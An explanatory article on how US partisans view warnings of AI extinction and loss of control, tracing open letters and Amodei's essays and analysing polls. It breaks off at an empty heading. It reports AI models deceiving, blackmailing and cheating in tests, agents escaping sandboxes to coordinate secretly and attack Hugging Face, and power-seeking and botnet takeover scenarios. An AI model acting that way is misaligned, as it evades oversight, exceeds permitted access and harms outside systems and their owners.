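# How Democrats and Republicans receive warnings of extinction and loss of control from AI

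## What are the extinction and loss-of-control warnings, and who made them?

Since 2023, leading AI scientists and the heads of the largest AI companies have publicly warned that advanced AI could escape human control or cause human extinction. The warnings began as open letters that circulated mainly among specialists, and by September 2026 reporters were asking the US president about them. Whether Democrats and Republicans respond to them differently affects what Congress can do about AI.

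Four warnings shaped the debate most. An open letter in March 2023 called for a pause in training the largest AI systems. A one-sentence statement in May 2023 named extinction as a risk from AI. A third text, in October 2025, called for a prohibition on superintelligence. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asked the whole industry to slow down.

### Extinction, loss of control and misuse

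In the extinction framing, the risk is that AI ends the human race. In the loss-of-control framing, the risk is that AI systems act against human wishes and nobody can stop or correct them. Loss of control could lead to extinction, but people might instead live on under systems they cannot switch off, or suffer an expensive disaster and recover. Extinction could also happen without loss of control, if a person used an obedient AI system to design and release a pathogen that killed everybody.

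Survey questions often combine extinction and loss of control. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked an audience at Harvard how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", a wording they adapted from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Someone who gives a high number may be thinking of either extinction or disempowerment.

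Warnings about misuse differ from these because the danger comes from the person giving the orders. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses" appearing in a data centre around 2027, with 50 million minds, each more capable than any Nobel laureate and many times faster than a human. A national security adviser would first want to know what this country intends and whether it might take over the world on its own. Amodei calls these autonomy risks, and they correspond to loss of control. Even if the country simply followed instructions, terrorists could use it to cause destruction, or a dictator or a rogue company could use it to seize power. Amodei lists these as two kinds of misuse, alongside the risks of economic disruption and the indirect effects of very fast change.

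Misuse and loss of control also have different remedies. According to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), protection against misuse depends on the safeguards developers build and how they test them, while keeping control of a model depends on how carefully they train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong.

The older argument for why AI would act against its makers' wishes is that training teaches it to seek power. Developers train a model to reach many different goals in many settings, and gaining power and resources helps with almost all of them. The model therefore learns to seek power in general, and a capable enough model would seek it at human expense. Amodei rejects this as proof of doom because he thinks it rests on hidden assumptions, above all that a model pursues one narrow goal single-mindedly. He also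 rejects the reassuring view that a model trained to obey would have no source of dangerous impulses, since researchers have already seen models deceive, blackmail and cheat in tests. He thinks training is hard to predict and some of the odd behaviour it produces will be persistent and destructive, so the risk is real but not inevitable. People who warn of loss of control can therefore disagree widely about how likely it is.

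### The two warnings of 2023

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that has campaigned since 2014 against large-scale risks from new technology. In *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (22 March 2023), it asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. The signatories described the pause as a step back from a "dangerous race" and said they did not want to halt AI development in general.

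Their reasons ranged from propaganda and lost jobs to "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The list ended with the question "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" The body of the letter warns of loss of control and several more familiar harms, but does not use the word "extinction". Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal professor and one of the founders of modern machine learning, signed on 29 March, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak also signed, and the letter eventually had 31,810 signatures.

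Two months later, the heads of the leading laboratories, whom the letter had asked to stop, signed a warning themselves. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, published it on 30 May 2023. In the single sentence of the *Statement on AI Risk*, the signatories call for the world to make preventing extinction from AI "a global priority", as it should with dangers like pandemics and nuclear war. CAIS kept the statement short on purpose. In a brief preamble, it explained that experts found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to make it common knowledge how many shared that concern.

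The sentence carried weight because of who signed it. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton did, both founders of the field and winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. So did Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei. The Center for AI Safety also noted in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that professors from Chinese universities had signed and that no leaders from Meta had. Other signatories include Bill Gates and Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat.

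The CAIS statement is the purest example of the extinction framing. It contains no account of how extinction would happen, so a reader may imagine rebellious machines or a terrorist with a capable AI assistant. It also includes no specific policy proposal, so Altman, Hassabis and Amodei could sign it and continue building AI. A person can agree that extinction risk deserves priority and still oppose a pause, a licensing scheme or any other particular rule.

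### Superintelligence and the call to slow down

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released the third warning, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which again included a demand. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", until scientists broadly agree that the work will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The preamble lists concerns that include economic obsolescence, losses of freedom and control, and "potential human extinction".

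Descriptions of how much the statement demands differ. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook, signed it and maintained that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". In his view, it only required adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers think might kill everyone. The statement's text uses the word "prohibition", and Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) called it a ban in its headline.

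Hinton and Bengio signed again, this time with a much less technical group, when the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) names the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, the papal adviser Paolo Benanti, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, and Prince Harry and Meghan, along with political figures as far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. The names the institute announced do not include Altman, Hassabis or Amodei, although researchers from their companies signed. The call had about 65,000 signatures within weeks, according to the institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, and 134,015 in August 2026, according to its list of letters.

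The statement's central word, "superintelligence", has since gained a second meaning. An executive order of September 2026 made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for all AI, as Compton reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). People asked about superintelligence after that date may be thinking of an ordinary chatbot.

Until the summer of 2026, the warnings concerned systems that did not yet exist. Then AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, began escaping companies' test environments. In July, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) traced the attack, which lasted several days, to an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents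 that were supposed to be isolated had communicated there, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into outside systems during security tests. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage from the Hugging Face attack was small.

Lab employees had already signed a letter in July asking the US government to help build the means to pace AI development. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, reports 1,134 signers, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the number at about 1,337. In early September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", as quoted in The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*,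 says his resignation brought the safety debate to public attention and describes a surge of outrage among the public and in Congress.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called on AI companies, including his own, to make their models more capable at a slower rate. His first reason was that AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, a loop known as recursive self-improvement, which could outrun people's ability to understand and control the result. His second was the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same disposition could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This scenario involves loss of control but not human extinction.

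The plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic committed to immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law prevented this. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei insisted that pacing does not mean halting. He thought the 2023 proposal for a pause had "made little sense" because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. In his November follow-up, he still called a pause infeasible and undesirable.

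Musk, whose companies also build AI, replied "Dario is right". Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised outside evaluators the same access at OpenAI. Hassabis also agreed, according to Isaac (2026) in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*. President Trump dismissed the idea within days.

Some signatories want a prohibition, some want a slower pace, and the 2023 statement on extinction calls only for concern. A poll respondent who has "heard the warnings" may therefore have heard any of these messages.

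### Who counts as a Democrat or a Republican

Most pollsters rely on self-identification, asking people whether they think of themselves as Democrats, Republicans, independents or something else. Self-identification requires no party membership, and it can differ from the party under which someone registered to vote. Pollsters commonly then ask independents whether they lean toward one of the parties. Those who do are called leaners, and most of them vote much as that party's members do.

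Some polling organisations count leaners, independents who lean towards a party, with that party, and others count them as independents. The partisan gap is the share of Democrats giving an answer minus the share of Republicans giving it, in percentage points, so a positive figure means a larger share of Democrats gave that answer. Leaners tend to hold their party's views less firmly, so a poll that counts them as independents will often show a wider gap than one that counts them with the party, even if both asked the same question in the same week.

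Other pollsters group people by past vote. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a September 2026 Politico poll that compared people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 with people who voted for Trump. This method leaves out everyone who stayed home or was too young to vote. It also groups an independent who chose Trump once with lifelong Republicans, even if that voter's views have since changed. Trump voters and Republicans overlap heavily, but if one poll reports on Trump voters and a later one on Republicans, the switch can look like a change of opinion.

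Pollsters measure ideology separately from party by asking people to place themselves on a scale that usually runs from very liberal to very conservative. The answers track party closely but not exactly, since many Democrats call themselves moderate and some call themselves conservative. The scale can also hide disagreement about AI. A Republican who wants government to leave business alone and a Republican who distrusts large technology companies on religious or populist grounds may both answer "very conservative" but want opposite things from Congress.

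### Why reception by party matters

Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to get past a filibuster, and one party seldom holds that many seats, so a federal law on AI safety will usually need support from both parties. That support is easiest to find while voters can't tell which party a politician belongs to from his or her position on AI. Once worry about AI becomes identified with one party, politicians in the other party who share it risk a primary challenge for admitting it, and may vote against a bill they think is sensible.

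Amodei believes that something like this has already happened once. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he argues that in 2023 and 2024 some of the "least sensible voices" on AI risk became the most prominent, using language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and making demands that the evidence didn't support. He thought a backlash was inevitable and that the issue would become "culturally polarized and therefore gridlocked". This is the impression of a company head with a stake in the rules, and it doesn't distinguish the mood among policymakers from the opinions of voters, even though politicians can divide over a danger that their supporters see in much the same way.

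Some AI laws can pass even when the issue is identified with one party. California, where Democrats hold the governorship and both legislative chambers, enacted Senate Bill 53 in 2025. It requires AI companies to be open about their safety protocols, protects whistleblowers and sets up a channel for reporting critical incidents. A party that controls a state government can act without the other party, but that is harder in Congress, which has the power to override state laws.

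## What do polls about AI catastrophe measure?

Published figures for how many Americans believe in an AI catastrophe range from about 4% to over 70%, mostly because the polls asked different questions. The lowest figure is from Rethink Priorities (2023), a think tank that asked US adults in April 2023 to pick the most likely cause of human extinction. The highest is from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in late September. Its interviewers asked people how concerned they were.

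Other polls fall between these. In April 2023, the polling company YouGov asked both how concerned people were about AI catastrophe and how likely they thought it was. Rethink Priorities (2023) polled again that June on the CAIS statement. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument.

| Type of question | Answer counted | Share | Poll |
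|---|---|---|---|
| Concern | Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 |
| Priority | Agree that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority | 59% | Rethink Priorities, June 2023 |
| Concern | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% | YouGov, April 2023 |
| Likelihood, no time limit | At least somewhat likely that AI will end humanity | 44% | YouGov, April 2023 |
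| Likelihood | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% | Jain, June 2026 |
| Likelihood within 50 years | At least moderately likely | 22% | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 |
| Likelihood within 10 years | At least moderately likely | 9% | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 |
| Likeliest cause | Name AI as the likeliest cause of extinction | 4% | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 |

Changes in opinion over time can't explain most of this variation. The April 2023 figures alone range from 4% to 46%, and the two pollsters collected them within about two weeks of each other.

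### Concern and possibility

YouGov asked how concerned people were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Somebody who answers "very concerned" may mean that the event is likely, that it would be terrible, or that the thought makes them anxious. Rethink Priorities pointed out this ambiguity and asked separately how much people worried in their daily lives about any negative effects of AI. It estimated that 72% worried only a little or not at all, and fewer than 10% worried a lot or more. YouGov's 46% therefore probably includes many people who rarely think about the subject.

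People also distinguish how likely a disaster is from how bad it would be when a survey has separate questions for each. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024), 400 registered voters and 120 AI researchers rated the likelihood and impact of 18 AI risks. Both groups rated existential risks, such as the collapse of civilisation, as much less likely than economic or ethical risks but much more damaging. A question about concern combines both judgements in one answer, so reported concern can be high even for a scenario that people think is unlikely, if they think it would be very damaging.

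Quinnipiac's question is milder than YouGov's. Its interviewers asked about the prospect that "future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival", which falls short of AI actually ending the human race. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, takes the 73% result to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk to humanity's survival. That is fair if "a risk" can be very small. The difference between 46% and 73% does not show that concern rose by 27 points in three years, because the two pollsters used different words, and one interviewed by telephone while the other used an online panel. Some rise is plausible, though, after the AI break-ins of summer 2026.

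Concern about human survival also differs from concern about loss of control. When Quinnipiac made people choose which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. In the same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worry AI models will act on their own to harm people. These results are compatible because someone who worries about both dangers can still consider one greater.

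Questions about whether AI "could" destroy humanity are the easiest to agree with. A pollster who asks one can expect a large majority to say yes, because it is hard to be certain that it couldn't. Before asking about concern, YouGov let people say that it was "impossible" for AI to end the human race, and only 10% did. The rest include people who think the chance is remote. Asking about the size of the risk is more informative. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll that did so, in which about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk.

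Headlines often blur this difference. The voters in Jain's poll said extinction was *likely*, but the headline described them as believing that AI *could* end humanity, a much weaker belief that presumably many more voters hold.

YouGov's poll also gives some idea of how much concern the question format itself generates. Before naming any cause, YouGov asked about the end of the human race in general, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. Later, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race, even though anyone concerned about that ought to be concerned about extinction in general. YouGov explained this as a case of the conjunction fallacy, in which a specific and vivid event seems more probable than the broader category it belongs to. A quarter of respondents were concerned about an alien invasion wiping out humanity. It seems unlikely that a quarter of Americans give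 aliens much thought, so part of the 46% for AI may also come from people reacting to a frightening idea the pollster has just raised.

### Likelihood

A question about likelihood comes closer to measuring belief, but the answers depend on the time limit and the answer scale. YouGov's question about AI set no time limit, so respondents could have had very different periods in mind. When YouGov asked about human extinction from any cause, 18% thought it at least somewhat likely within a decade and 51% within a millennium. In the Rethink Priorities poll, the share who thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely rose from 9% to 22% when the period went from 10 years to 50. The most common answer for both periods was "not at all likely".

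The labels on the scale explain some of the remaining gap between 22% and YouGov's 44%. YouGov's "somewhat likely" probably sets a lower threshold than Rethink Priorities' "moderately likely". Rethink Priorities also offered "slightly likely", which its headline figure excludes. Someone who thinks there is a one in ten chance that AI will kill everyone might well choose that answer.

Asking for a number avoids this problem but creates others. In earlier work by Rethink Priorities on extinction from AI by 2100, the most common estimate was about 1%, while the median was about 15%. Most people would not board an aircraft with a 15% chance of crashing, yet someone who gives that estimate for extinction can truthfully call it unlikely. The low percentages in likelihood polls therefore include people who *expect* or nearly expect a catastrophe, but leave out many who think the chance is too high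 to ignore.

People might also hide a belief that makes them look foolish. To check, Rethink Priorities asked its April respondents to guess what share of Americans thought AI extinction at least moderately likely within ten years. The average guess was 18% and the median 13%, somewhat above the 9% who said so themselves. Some respondents may have hidden their own fears, or they may have overestimated other people's. Either way, the difference is too small to bring the 9% close to the figures for concern.

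The 27% in The Argument's poll is lower than YouGov's 44% from three years earlier, although AI had become far more capable in between. Differences between the polls may explain the gap more simply than a fall in belief. The Argument polled registered voters, who are older on average than all adults, and YouGov had found adults under 30 twice as likely as those over 65 to be concerned about AI ending humanity (60% against 30%). YouGov also listed AI among nine possible causes of extinction, which may have encouraged people to treat each as a real possibility. Only 6% of the voters in The Argument's poll listed AI among their top two issues, so people can believe extinction is likely without treating AI as a priority.

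### Priority and the likeliest cause

The CAIS statement on extinction risk, which Altman and Hinton signed, is a claim about what governments should do. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can agree with it, and someone who thinks the danger is real can still disagree because another problem is more pressing. In the June 2023 poll, 59% agreed and 26% disagreed. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* then asked a new sample for their reasons, and many who disagreed argued that other threats were more imminent. The 59% is therefore a reasonable estimate of how many people agree with the statement, but a poor estimate of how many expect AI to cause extinction.

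At the other extreme, 4% of respondents named AI as the most likely cause of extinction, compared with 42% for nuclear war and 8% for a pandemic, the next lowest. Each respondent could pick only one cause, so someone who ranked AI a close second counts the same as someone who thinks the idea absurd. YouGov had people rate every cause separately, and AI ranked fifth of nine for concern, behind nuclear weapons, world war, a pandemic and climate change.

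Forcing respondents to choose can also produce a partisan gap that has little to do with AI. Rethink Priorities estimated that 6% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats picked AI, and noted that Democrats were far more likely to pick climate change. Some Republicans who didn't pick climate change seem to have picked AI instead.

### Agreement, alternatives and earlier questions

Some respondents agree with almost any statement a pollster reads to them, out of politeness, haste or lack of an opinion. Survey researchers call this acquiescence, and it inflates agreement in agree-disagree questions. The AI Policy Institute, an American think tank that advocates safety rules for AI, used this format to ask about loss of control. Its *AI Crosstabs* (2026) reports that 84% of likely voters surveyed in June 2026 agreed that "there is a serious risk of losing control of these systems" and that "Congress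 should ensure this risk is addressed". The question combines a claim about danger with a claim about Congress and presents no opposing view. Someone who doubts the danger but thinks Congress should monitor it cannot answer accurately.

In the same poll, support for a ban depended heavily on the alternative offered. The institute described a temporary ban on building AI systems more powerful than today's until research showed they would be safe. The ban was chosen by 63% of respondents when the alternative was no regulation, but by 21% when it was mandatory safety measures for advanced models, though the description of the ban hardly changed. Most of those who chose the ban in the first version evidently wanted some kind of rule and chose the only one offered. A campaigner could therefore quote either number accurately and give opposite impressions of public opinion.

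Leaving out a middle answer has a similar effect. Roser shows that when the Pew Research Center asked Americans whether AI made them more concerned or more excited, 37% took the middle option and only 9% said more excited. When Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's daily lives, 34% said more good. The questions differ, but people with mixed views have to choose another answer when a poll offers no middle option.

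The way a poll describes AI can shift answers. In January 2023 Monmouth University found that 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm, and three months later Rethink Priorities put the figure at 48%. *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) suggests that Monmouth's description of AI as "computers that can think for themselves" may have made people think of hostile machines. Rethink Priorities also offered finer gradations of good and harm, so the description may not explain the whole gap.

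Earlier questions in a poll can prime people by bringing to mind a thought that affects their later answers. YouGov faced this criticism in April 2023 over a poll of 20,810 adults. The poll asked whether AI would overtake human intelligence, then whether respondents supported a pause, in a question that quoted the open letter's "profound risks to society and humanity", and then about extinction. Critics objected that respondents had by then heard one side of the argument. YouGov repeated the poll with 1,000 adult citizens, dropping the intelligence question and moving the pause question to the end. Concern about extinction was 46% in both polls.

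This is good evidence that the pause question didn't cause the result. Priming may still have affected the 46% figure, because people in the second poll answered several questions about the end of the human race before being asked about AI.

YouGov also randomly assigned each person in the second sample one of three wordings of the pause question. Support was 57% with no arguments, 61% with the letter's argument and 60% with arguments on both sides. YouGov concluded that wording had little effect, but each group had only about 330 people. With groups that small, differences of less than about 8 points can easily arise by chance, so the test could have missed a moderate effect.

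Many answers on AI are also not very firm. In the summer of 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, re-interviewed 1,241 people about four months after their first interview. On a scale where 1 would mean perfectly consistent answers, its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a correlation between people's first and second answers of 0.64 on whether AI would be good or bad for the country and 0.55 on new data centres nearby. Some people had real reasons to change their minds, and even reports of how often they used AI correlated at only 0.66. The Center did not test extinction questions, but answers about an event that nobody has experienced are unlikely to be steadier. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) reviewed research on public opinion about AI for the Centre for the Governance of AI in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* and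 warned that results depend heavily on framing, sampling and timing. They found few good studies that repeat the same question over the years.

### Who answers, and who pays

In a probability-based poll, the pollster picks people at random, so nobody can volunteer. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) has live interviewers call randomly generated telephone numbers, and Pew and Annenberg use online panels whose members they recruited at random, mostly by post. In an opt-in poll, people sign up on a website to answer surveys, usually for small rewards. YouGov uses such a panel, Rethink Priorities used one called Prolific, and the AI Policy Institute recruits through several web panels.

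Pollsters of both kinds then adjust their samples to resemble the population. AP-NORC (2026), a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, weights its respondents by age, gender, region, race, education and 2024 presidential vote. Rethink Priorities used a more elaborate method, multilevel regression and poststratification. It estimated how each answer varied with traits such as age, education and party, then used the known mix of those traits in the adult population to predict how all adults would have answered. These methods correct for having too many graduates or too few Republicans in the sample, but they correct for having too many people who like computers only if the pollster measures that too.

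Roser left opt-in polls out of his comparison. As a warning, he cites one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to its randomly recruited panel, 3% agreed. Careless or joking respondents especially distort polls of rare beliefs, since a few of them can raise the result to several times the true figure. They matter less for an opinion that half the country holds.

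It is unclear whether an opt-in panel would overstate or understate concern about AI. YouGov found that 63% of frequent users of AI tools were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them, so a panel with too many frequent users would overstate concern. Rethink Priorities found that people who seldom used the internet were, if anything, more concerned about AI than others, so a panel with too few of them would understate it. Panel type doesn't explain the spread from 4% to 73%. The highest figure comes from randomly dialled telephone calls and the lowest from an opt-in panel.

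Sponsors influence results mainly by choosing what to ask and which answers to publicise. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) presents the June poll under headings such as "Partisan differences are negligible". That is true of several items, including a bill to require safety tests, which 72% of each party supported. But when the choice was between a ban and no regulation, 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans chose the ban. The institute published its full questions and crosstabs, so readers can check the headings against the numbers. A sponsor's results don't always favour its cause. Rethink Priorities hoped its work would inform efforts to reduce AI risk, but it published the least alarming figures of 2023.

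### How large must a partisan gap be?

Pollsters usually report one margin of error, for the whole sample. In the AI Policy Institute's poll of 1,007 likely voters, it is 4.2 percentage points. The margin on a partisan gap is much wider, because each party's supporters make up only about a third of the sample and both groups' figures are uncertain. In this poll, 362 people called themselves Democrats and 339 called themselves Republicans.

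Suppose about half of each party gives a certain answer. The variance of a single yes-or-no response is then 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Dividing it by the number of people in a group gives the variance of that group's percentage. The two groups are separate samples, so their variances add up, and the square root of the sum is the standard error of the gap. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the 95% margin:

1.96 × √(0.25/362 + 0.25/339) ≈ 0.074, or 7.4 points

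The 7.4-point margin on the gap assumes simple random samples in which everyone counts equally. Weighting makes some respondents count more than others, which makes the results less precise. The design effect is the factor by which this raises the variance. The Annenberg Public Policy Center reported a design effect of 1.68 for its survey of February and March 2026. Applying that figure here multiplies the margin by its square root, about 1.3, and raises it to 9.6 points, the same as for simple random samples of only 215 Democrats and 202 Republicans. The AI Policy Institute's own margin of 4.2 points implies a design effect of about 1.85, which would make the margin on the gap about 10.1 points. Strictly, neither calculation applies to an opt-in panel, where bias in who signs up adds to the error from chance.

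A poll that finds Democrats 3 points more worried than Republicans, with a margin of error of 9.6 points on that gap, is consistent with anything from a Republican lead of about 7 points to a Democratic lead of about 13. Even if the parties held identical views, more than half of such polls would show a gap of at least 3 points in either direction. Such a result therefore doesn't establish that Democrats are more worried or that the parties agree. To detect a true gap of 3 points, a pollster would need roughly 3,600 Democrats and 3,600 Republicans in a total sample of about 10,000.

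A 10-point gap is borderline. Its range is 0.4 to 19.6 points, which just excludes zero, but with the institute's larger design effect the range would just include zero. Such a gap is probably real, though its size is very uncertain. It is weaker evidence if somebody looked through many questions to find it, because among 20 questions on which the parties truly agree, one will on average show a gap beyond the margin by chance.

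Margins of error shrink as answers move away from 50%. On the institute's loss-of-control question, 87% of Democrats and 82% of Republicans agreed, but that 5-point gap is still smaller than its margin of error, which is about 7 points. The 17-point gap on the ban is much larger than its margin.

Several polls that show the same small gap are better evidence than any one of them. Averaging four independent polls of this size halves the margin of error, to about 5 points, provided they asked comparable questions. If all four used the same slanted wording, the average will be just as slanted. By September 2026, some gaps were large enough to be clear from a single poll. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious.

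## Did Democrats and Republicans differ in 2023?

In 2023 Democrats and Republicans gave nearly identical answers about extinction from AI, but they differed about AI in general. Republicans were more pessimistic about its effects on society and daily life, and Democrats were more supportive of having a federal agency regulate it.

### Extinction

YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), conducted on 3 April, was one of the year's first polls and its largest. Of 20,810 adults, 46% were concerned about AI ending the human race, with no obvious difference between the parties. If about a third of respondents identified with each party, the margin of error on the partisan gap was only about 2 points.

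YouGov repeated the question on 20 November with 1,989 adults, and total concern had fallen from 46% to 43%. The share who were not concerned at all rose from 17% to 23%, a change too large to attribute to chance. Eight months of warnings, including the CAIS statement on extinction risk, had evidently not made the public more anxious. A large shift in one party's concern is also unlikely, unless the other party moved the opposite way.

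The polling company Morning Consult interviewed 2,203 adults online in the same week as YouGov's first poll. In Morning Consult's *National Tracking Poll #2304010* (2023), 38% of both Democrats and Republicans were very concerned that AI could pose an existential threat to humans. Another 28% of Democrats and 27% of Republicans were somewhat concerned. Overall, 63% of respondents were concerned, much more than in YouGov's poll. "Existential threat" is a vaguer phrase than "the end of the human race", and respondents had already read that Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak wanted a pause. Both could have raised concern, but evidently not more in one party than in the other.

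The gap between Democratic men and women was larger than the gap between the parties. Among Democrats, 44% of men and 31% of women were very concerned, compared with 37% of Republican men and 38% of Republican women.

Ideology made little difference either. Counting both levels of concern, 66% of liberals, 58% of moderates and 67% of conservatives were concerned. The figure for moderates is lower mainly because 18% of them had no opinion, about twice the share among liberals or conservatives. Among people with an opinion, 72% of liberals, 71% of moderates and 74% of conservatives were concerned, although moderates were less often *very* concerned.

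The results by education follow the same pattern. Concern was 61% among people without a bachelor's degree, 63% among those with one and 70% among those with a postgraduate degree. People without a degree were also the most likely to have no opinion. Among people with an opinion, the figures were 73%, 70% and 75%, so education seems to have affected whether people had a view more than which view they had.

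In June, within days of the CAIS statement's publication, YouGov asked 2,000 adult citizens whether they agreed with the statement, using its exact wording. YouGov's *Views on AI* (2023) shows that 55% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans agreed, and 21% of each party disagreed. Independents agreed as often but were less likely to disagree, because 32% of them were unsure. The gap was slightly larger between people who voted for Biden in 2020 (61% agreed) and those who voted for Trump (56%), but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

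Rethink Priorities polled the same statement in June and found 59% agreement. It highlighted only one demographic difference, which was by age. Adults aged 18 to 24 were the most likely to disagree, though a majority of them still agreed.

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) launched that summer with a YouGov poll of 1,001 voters, conducted on 18–21 July. According to AIPI's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans believed that AI could eventually threaten the human race's existence. Both figures are so high partly because respondents only had to consider such a threat possible at some point.

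AIPI also found 70% agreement with the CAIS wording, compared with 55% among all adult citizens in a YouGov poll six weeks earlier. Part of the difference comes from AIPI's decision to interview voters, who had also agreed more often than adult citizens overall in June. The rest may reflect AIPI's other questions, which covered catastrophes, automated hacking and AI weapons.

### AI in daily life

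The parties looked much less alike when pollsters asked about AI in general. On Pew Research Center's regular question about AI in daily life, the national share who were more concerned than excited rose from 37% in November 2021 to 38% in December 2022 and 52% in the summer of 2023 (Pew Research Center, 2026). Most of the increase came in the months when ChatGPT was spreading and the first warnings appeared.

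Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats in 2023, as they had been in 2021. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) reports that 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats, counting leaners with their party, were more concerned than excited in 2023, a gap of 13 points. In 2021 the Democratic figure was 31%, and the national figure of 37% implies that the Republican figure was in the low or mid-40s. Concern rose by roughly 15 points in both parties, so the gap hardly changed.

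In YouGov's June poll, Democrats and Republicans agreed with the CAIS statement equally often, but 40% of Republicans thought AI's overall effect on society was negative, compared with 29% of Democrats. The same people answered both questions, so differences between pollsters or dates can't explain why the parties diverged on only one of them.

One likely explanation is that the general questions also measure hope. Pew asks people to weigh excitement against concern, so a Democrat who fears extinction but also expects new medicines may choose the middle option. A question about extinction doesn't measure that hope. In YouGov's June poll, 38% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's effect on society positive. *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), a review of about 28 surveys by the research group AI Impacts, also associates optimism about AI with being a Democrat, and with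 being young, male and college-educated. But Rethink Priorities had found in April that supporters of both parties were more positive than independents.

Republicans were also wary of uses of AI that have nothing to do with human survival. When YouGov asked how schools should respond to AI, 35% of Republicans and 21% of Democrats wanted them to focus on preventing students from using it, a position people can hold without believing that AI will kill anyone.

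Age may contribute a little, because Republicans are older on average. Older people were more negative about AI's effects but, in YouGov's smaller April poll, less concerned about extinction, so an older party could be warier of AI in general without being more afraid of extinction. The effect is probably small. In June, about 41% of people aged 45 and over called AI's effect on society negative, compared with 27% of younger adults. Even if the share of people aged 45 and over were 15 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, age would account for only about 2 points of the 11-point gap. Morning Consult also found the youngest and oldest adults about equally concerned about an existential threat.

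Democrats and Republicans also gave the same answers to Morning Consult's question, which did not contain two parts of the CAIS statement that could have hidden some Republican fear. The statement calls for a "global priority" and mentions pandemics, and both may have put off Republicans after three years of partisan argument over Covid-19.

### Was the issue nonpartisan?

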